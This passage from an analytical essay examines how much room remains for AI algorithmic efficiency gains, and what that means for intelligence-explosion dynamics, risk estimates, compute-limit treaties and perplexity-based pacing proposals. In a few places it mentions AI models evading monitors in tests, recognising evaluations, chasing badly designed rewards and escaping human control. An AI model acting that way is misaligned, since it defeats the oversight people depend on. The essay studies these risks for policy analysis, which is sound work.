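Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that the loop would last long enough for the ceiling to matter. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and that a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments a company can run. They would consider a software explosion about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input.

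The disagreement is about how well labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1. In their scenario, there are 30 AI workers for each human researcher, each 30 times as fast, so they supply 900 times as much labour. With equal weights on labour and compute, that raises research effort 30-fold. Erdil and Barnett point to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that figure and the same weights, 900 times as much labour would raise research effort only about 4.5-fold, and unlimited labour only fivefold. Erdil and Barnett conclude that the explosion would end before software improved tenfold.

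If they are right, it makes little difference whether 6 or 16 orders of magnitude remain. But they concede that their evidence is weak, and a factory's machines are a poor guide to how many experiments a researcher needs. A better researcher can choose more informative experiments or run smaller ones. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) sets out the same dispute over whether the growing difficulty of finding ideas or limited compute would block the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing the compute limit by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. It notes that this would be expensive, and proposes the cheaper option of surveying managers about how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers,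 twice the compute, or both.

Fixed hardware could cause another problem if the best improvements work only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Researchers could keep discovering better algorithms after the AI systems had stopped improving.

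The transformer and some other past improvements seem to have become more valuable with scale. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms suggest that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may also work poorly in models below a certain size, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. The evidence for this is only suggestive.

But this history may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Developers who expect to have ten times as much compute soon have good reason to look for methods that suit larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that if compute stopped growing, researchers or AI systems might find methods that make better use of the hardware they had. They could also search at whatever scale their company had already reached. Headroom therefore changes as hardware grows. An explosion that began after companies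 had trained models with 10³² FLOP could use methods that don't help at 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Fast progress on only some parts

AI systems might also become very good at improving some parts of training while making little difference to others. Suppose a training run uses 50 units of compute on one process and 50 on another, and AI cuts the compute needed for the first by a factor of 1,000. The total falls from 100 units to 50.05, less than a twofold gain. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that stalls in this way a growth spurt.

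A spurt can also end because one component reaches its limit. If software uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, better code can at most double the software's speed. AI systems are already good at speeding up code, because a quick test shows whether the new version is faster. Improvements to a network's architecture may offer much larger gains, but they take longer and cost more to check. The total remaining room could therefore be very large even if the part AI can easily reach is almost gone. A measurement of *r* taken during a spurt would be misleadingly high.

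The NanoGPT speedrun provides some evidence of this pattern. METR found that agents made cheap gains at first, but the gains largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the whole loop is strong enough to sustain itself today. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if a one-point increase in the score made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Scores have risen by 16 points since early 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold, and the reported fourfold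 gain is probably too high.

The 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown threefold a year. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now estimates for the whole training recipe, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. The conclusion that AI isn't yet accelerating by itself therefore depends on how fast efficiency has grown, which is disputed. The calculation doesn't depend on headroom, because it tests only whether the loop is self-sustaining now.

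### Efficiency and capability

Many copies of a weak researcher may never match one strong researcher, so a single measure of software progress can hide another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion to happen.

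Without progress in capability, people still have to do the tasks AI can't, which limits research output. At the paper's main estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another, an AI that can do half the tasks can raise output to at most about six times what the human staff would produce alone, however efficient it becomes. For an AI that can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370 times. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

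Tadepalli calculates a separate *r* for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software rather than compute.

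Both values were above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations, and the value for efficiency was usually the lower of the two. The 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence, and the model leaves out limits on training and experimental compute. The past rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

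The model sets no ceiling on software efficiency, so the 49 per cent figure doesn't account for headroom. A ceiling would eventually end an acceleration, but it wouldn't prevent one from starting unless efficiency was already close to the ceiling.

### Generation time

A new AI system can't help with research until someone has designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of this loop the "generation time". It could be seconds for an agent rewriting its own instructions, months for a new training run, or decades for a new way of making chips. Most growth equations instead treat improvement as continuous.

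Ord describes an example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore happen within four years. This happens only because the time between improvements keeps shrinking towards zero. If that time has a minimum, only finitely many improvements can happen before any given date, so growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

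Suppose the generation time can't fall below one month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and each later one takes a month. Ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 doublings, would then take a little over six years instead of just under four. Generation time matters most when headroom is large, because if only one order of magnitude were available, AI systems would reach the ceiling before the one-month limit had any effect.

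Ord considers this kind of limit likely. With such a limit, he expects growth to accelerate at first as AI systems shorten the loop, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off near a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden also tested a version of their model in which developers must retrain each new system. Their results barely changed, but they assumed that companies could keep shortening training runs as progress accelerated. Ord objects that a training run, or some other step in the loop, may eventually become impossible to shorten.

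Steady growth at machine speed could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating it, ten years of progress would happen every year. At the one-month limit in the example, software could improve more than 4,000-fold a year. Safety therefore depends less on whether growth would become infinite in theory than on how short the loop can get and how many times it can run before reaching a ceiling.

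### A sudden jump to a new paradigm

All of these models extend trends from current methods. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of headroom or a major paradigm shift. They consider a paradigm shift the more likely route, but their model does not include one.

Byrnes's main concern in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is a paradigm shift. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of human-level general intelligence, and thinks a different kind of learning algorithm could reach it. The evidence is the human brain. In Byrnes's view, most human intelligence comes from the cortex, which starts out more or less random and uses one fairly uniform learning method. Byrnes guesses that an AI using a similar method could learn from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card.

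Suppose current methods are almost at their limit, while a new one could be 1,000 times as efficient. Progress would be more sudden if Byrnes is right that researchers soon get close to the best an approach can do. If the gain took thousands of small discoveries over ten years, other companies and governments would have time to notice. If researchers could get most of it within months of the first working version, the new method might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability before many people outside the project noticed.

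The usual objection is that someone would already have found a method that powerful. Byrnes replies that valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, citing wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. These examples show that late discoveries happen, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is in a field with so many researchers and so much money. One reader of Byrnes's post noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but no better, which suggests a shared limit. Another replied that the limit might apply only to this family of methods, so a very different method could still do better.

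Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding the algorithm Byrnes describes, and the search could still take a long time. But cheaper computing makes it easier. A reader estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many small groups could then afford to test ideas at that scale.

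Byrnes's scenario requires plenty of headroom beyond current methods, and using that headroom has to take little compute. The compute bottleneck would do little to slow a system that could learn on a single graphics card. The scenario doesn't require *r* to be above 1, since human researchers could discover the method themselves and AI systems might need few further rounds of improvement.

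## How should uncertainty about the remaining room change an estimate of AI risk?

Forethought's estimate of the headroom spans ten orders of magnitude, and Cannell expects far less than its midpoint. An estimate of AI risk therefore has to average the risk over several amounts of headroom, weighted by how likely each is. This average can be quite different from the risk at the most likely amount, because large headroom may be dangerous enough to raise the average a lot even if it is unlikely.

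### A sum over scenarios

Let "risk" mean the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. We can split it up by headroom:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × risk if that scenario is true)

The numbers below are invented to show how the arithmetic works:

| Headroom | Probability | Risk in that case | Contribution to the total |
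|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Middling | 50% | 12% | 6 points |
| Large | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| Total | 100% | | 13.5 points |

The total risk is 13.5 per cent. There is only a one in five chance that the headroom is large, but that case accounts for 44 per cent of the total.

Someone who considered only the middle scenario would put the risk at 12 per cent, which is close to the right total, but partly by luck. Relative to that estimate, the small scenario lowers the total by 0.3 × 7, or 2.1 points, and the large one raises it by 0.2 × 18, or 3.6 points. If the risks were instead 5, 25 and 30 per cent, the total would be 20 per cent, and the middle scenario would overstate it. In the original example, a planner who used only the middle scenario would also make no preparations for the large one, which accounts for nearly half of the total risk.

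The total depends heavily on the large scenario. Doubling the risk there from 30 to 60 per cent would raise the total to 19.5 per cent, while doubling the risk in the small scenario would raise it to only 15 per cent.

Evidence that headroom is small also has to be strong to lower the total much. Suppose an experimental result is twice as likely if headroom is small as in either of the other two cases. The probabilities of the three cases become 46, 38 and 15 per cent, and the risk falls from 13.5 to 11.5 per cent. A result ten times as likely would lower it to 7.3 per cent. The optimiser experiments are probably weaker evidence than either, because we would expect similar results if most of the headroom were in a different kind of learning.

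### What published estimates leave out

Most published estimates of AI risk are single numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe in 2023, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That condition does not specify whether AI gets there through better algorithms or more chips. None of these figures, as quoted there, is broken down by how much room for efficiency remains.

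Two people can therefore agree on the overall risk but disagree about how much it depends on headroom. Suppose both use the probabilities in the table. One thinks the risk is 10 per cent whatever the headroom. The other thinks it is 2 per cent with small or middling headroom and 42 per cent with large headroom, which also gives an overall risk of 10 per cent. Proof that headroom was small would leave the first estimate unchanged and cut the second to 2 per cent.

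Forecasts of headroom are often just as hard to use. The forum post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* predicts that the brain's learning algorithm scales much better with data than today's networks do. It also predicts that the algorithm will run at scale on computers within ten years of its mathematics becoming public, and that within another ten it will be cheap enough for a startup to surpass the smartest person. When asked how confident these predictions were, the author answered "at least 10%". One reader thought it 60 per cent likely that the brain uses a radically different algorithm, but put the chance of anyone running it at scale that soon at far less than 5 per cent, because transistors have far fewer connections than neurons. The probabilities in the table should therefore describe headroom that people or AI systems could reach in the period the estimate covers.

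### What it would be worth to know

Learning the true headroom would change the average risk only if someone acted on it. Suppose a strict safety measure would halve the risk in every scenario, but is so burdensome that society would accept it only if it removed at least 8 percentage points of risk. Without knowing the headroom, people would reject the measure, because it would remove only 6.75 points on average. If they knew the headroom, they would adopt the measure only in the large case, which has a one-in-five chance and in which it removes 15 points. The overall risk would then fall from 13.5 to 10.5 per cent. After subtracting the measure's burden, which averages 1.6 points, knowing the headroom is worth 1.4 points, about a tenth of the original risk.

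If the measure's drawbacks came to only 2 points, it would be worth adopting in every scenario, and knowing the headroom would not change the decision. Research on headroom is most useful for choosing among policies with large drawbacks, such as long pauses or bans on research.

Finding out how much room remains can also be dangerous, because the surest way to show that there is a lot is to find a much more efficient method. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal evidence on how much AI speeds up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

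Mowshowitz summarises METR's main published conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no sign of strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is some evidence against very small headroom, but outsiders can't weigh it properly because the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redacted material.

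### Less time to correct mistakes

The remaining room for efficiency gains adds to risk partly by shortening the time between a warning and a disaster. Suppose models start evading their monitors in tests at one level of effective compute, and this behaviour becomes dangerous at 100 times that level. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers have two years to find a remedy. If it grows a hundredfold a year, they have one year. In a takeoff that packs ten years of tenfold growth into one year, they have about ten weeks.

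If training could become only ten times more efficient, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would also require about ten times as much hardware, which takes time to build and is hard to hide. If training could become a million times more efficient, developers could get that increase through better software on the chips they already had. Large headroom would also make Soares's sharp left turn more plausible, since a learner inside a model would have more room to outpace training.

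The risk estimate for each scenario also has to include a guess about how fast efficiency would improve, since a gain of ten orders of magnitude over 30 years would leave more time to respond than a gain of three in six months.

### More actors who could build a dangerous system

Efficiency gains also reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous system. Suppose training one takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. A thousandfold gain would reduce that to 10²⁴, and a millionfold gain would reduce it to 10²¹, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips could supply in about two days at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

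Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude from this kind of spread that the largest investors will usually still reach a new capability first, so they can test it and warn others while few people have it. They also conclude that the capability will later become widely available, so governments should use the interval to build defences or to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. Faster efficiency gains shorten that interval, and it would be very short if the compute needed to catch up falls 16- to 60-fold a year, as MIRI estimates.

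Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether small developers are catching up can depend on how we measure capability. They compare a developer with a fixed budget to one whose budget grows exponentially, and give both the same improvements in algorithms and hardware. In their model, halving a system's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much effective compute. Suppose the shared improvements multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, and the leader's spending also grows 4.5-fold. The small developer then halves its error rate every three years and the leader every year and a half:

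| Years | Small developer's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 points | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.9 points | 4 |
| 12 | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6 points | 16 |

The difference eventually shrinks towards zero, while the ratio keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the difference always shrinks towards zero on a measure with a maximum, such as a test score. On a measure without a maximum, it does so only if capability grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

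For some dangers, the difference matters more than the ratio. If a model needs to be right only 97 per cent of the time to help someone make a biological weapon, both developers in this example have such a model within six years, and the leader's extra accuracy does not by itself protect anyone. For other dangers, such as an attack on a network that a better model is defending, the ratio may matter more, and power would stay with the few who can afford the largest runs. Headroom affects the first kind of danger most, because once algorithms stop improving, a developer with a fixed budget can advance only as chips get cheaper.

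Followers also depend on leaders for many of their gains. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Following includes training on American models' outputs and adopting efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work. So if leaders slowed down, followers would probably slow down somewhat too, which makes a slowdown by one country less futile than it may seem.

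### Compute limits that lose force

Many proposals for controlling AI limit training compute, because large clusters of chips are expensive and easy to find compared with ideas. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, is one of the strictest. A coalition led by the United States and China would sort training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
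| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty's limits are low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. They would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

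Comparing the treaty's limits on chips and training shows that a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could do little that the treaty forbids. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, the cluster would take 18 days to do 10²² FLOP and about five years to do 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would change this. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce what takes 10²⁴ today, and the hidden cluster could finish it in 18 days. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters they monitor by two-thirds each year, and they would eventually have to monitor home computers.

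How far the erosion goes depends on how much room remains. If one order of magnitude remains, the erosion stops after about two years, and a training run of 10²² FLOP never does better than a run of 10²³ FLOP does now. If six remain, the 10²² FLOP run could eventually match what a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would achieve now.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, although they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They want this partly because of steady progress, and partly because progress can also come in jumps that give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip monitoring would miss it.

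The restrictions would cover research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the treaty, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers, and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument gets weaker as AI systems learn to do the research, since inspectors can't interview every copy of a model, but the treaty is meant to take effect before then.

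### When better algorithms need more compute

The case for restricting research is weaker if most algorithmic improvements depend on scale. Forethought argues that a cap on training runs would then also limit developers' gains from new algorithms. In Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures, efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, and about every seven or eight months when compute was growing. At the slower rate, it would be about seven years, instead of four, before a run of 10²² FLOP could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today.

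Even that may be too pessimistic about the cap, since almost all of that gain came from the transformer, which developers already use. But the treaty's cap is a million times higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it would leave room for many methods that don't work at that smaller scale. A brain-like method that needed little compute would fall under the cap too. Scale dependence is therefore a good reason to trust compute limits more against ordinary progress, but not against a new paradigm.

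The same argument counts against trying to slow algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought points out that larger runs make good ideas more obvious. At today's scale, a badly built transformer might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but nobody could overlook the improvement. Researchers forbidden to look for such methods might still come across them.

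Training compute is already a poor guide to what a model can do. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report general-purpose training runs only above that amount.

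### Limiting perplexity instead

One alternative is to limit what training achieves. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed doing this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the loss that language models are trained to reduce. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities for several models on the company's own code:

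| Log-perplexity | What appeared at about that level |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI. Developers now often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and one possible milestone is a successor to that method. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) could come as early as 2027, like the one in mathematics. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman,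 followed with a broader proposal on 30 November. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

Better algorithms don't weaken a perplexity limit the way they weaken a compute limit, because a more efficient developer reaches the same perplexity with fewer chips. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, made this point in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But if efficiency rises a thousandfold, many more developers can reach the limit, and an agreement among a few large companies won't bind them.

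Uncertainty about headroom also makes it hard to choose the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach, and that small improvements near that floor would mean large gains in intelligence. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the loss above it, which takes about 90 times as much effective compute on Fogelson and colleagues' figures. If the floor is 0.30, the same step takes about 3.5 times as much.

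### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

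| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. A limit on pretraining, Kaplan says, would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

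*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines that last problem in more detail. Companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use fully. If efficiency improved tenfold during a one-year limit, the first company to break the limit could jump ahead by most of that factor at once, and someone who stole the algorithms could give a rival the same advantage. With more headroom, more of this unused progress could build up.

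They still support the proposal because a delay gives people more time even if faster progress follows, and the stored progress does no harm if the limit lasts or developers lift it gradually. They would much prefer it to include a limit on algorithmic research for pretraining, which brings them close to MIRI's position. They also suspect that further reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without lowering perplexity.

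Kaplan would combine several measures: capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. This delay targets headroom most directly, because it slows the loop in which AI finds new efficiency gains and then benefits from them. But it wouldn't affect gains that people find, or a company that didn't take part.

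### Danger without headroom, and safety with it

Even if gradient descent can't become any more efficient, AI could become much more dangerous. At the rates Genewein and colleagues use, better chips and more investment together multiply training compute by about 3.75 a year, or by 1,000 in a little over five years. That growth could slow as costs rise, but nobody has shown that dangerous abilities require more compute than it will provide. The estimated risk should therefore be well above zero even if little room remains.

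Efficiency also helps safety researchers, who can train more test models on the same chips. AI systems that do research can study alignment as well as capabilities. If safety research sped up as much as everything else, a faster pace would reduce safety much less. Pachocki expects AI to contribute a lot to alignment and monitoring, but doubts that they will advance fast enough to make it safe to speed up pretraining as much as possible. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

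More capable models may also behave better. IT之家 reports that among recent Claude models, an automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that larger models are better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not be real. Fogelson and colleagues add that a lower rate of bad behaviour doesn't guarantee less harm, since each instance can do more damage. If the rate halved every year while the damage from each instance tripled, expected harm would grow by 50% every year.

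The effect of headroom on risk also depends on how well institutions work. Suppose strong institutions and good alignment methods lowered the risks in the original table to 2, 4 and 8 per cent, while weak ones raised them to 10, 25 and 60. With the same probabilities for headroom, the total risk would be 4.2 per cent in a well-prepared world and 27.5 per cent in a badly prepared one. Moving from small to large headroom would add 6 percentage points of risk in the well-prepared world and 50 in the badly prepared one. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a government can reduce the danger from large headroom without knowing whether it exists. However, large headroom could itself weaken institutions by giving them less time to prepare and more developers to oversee.
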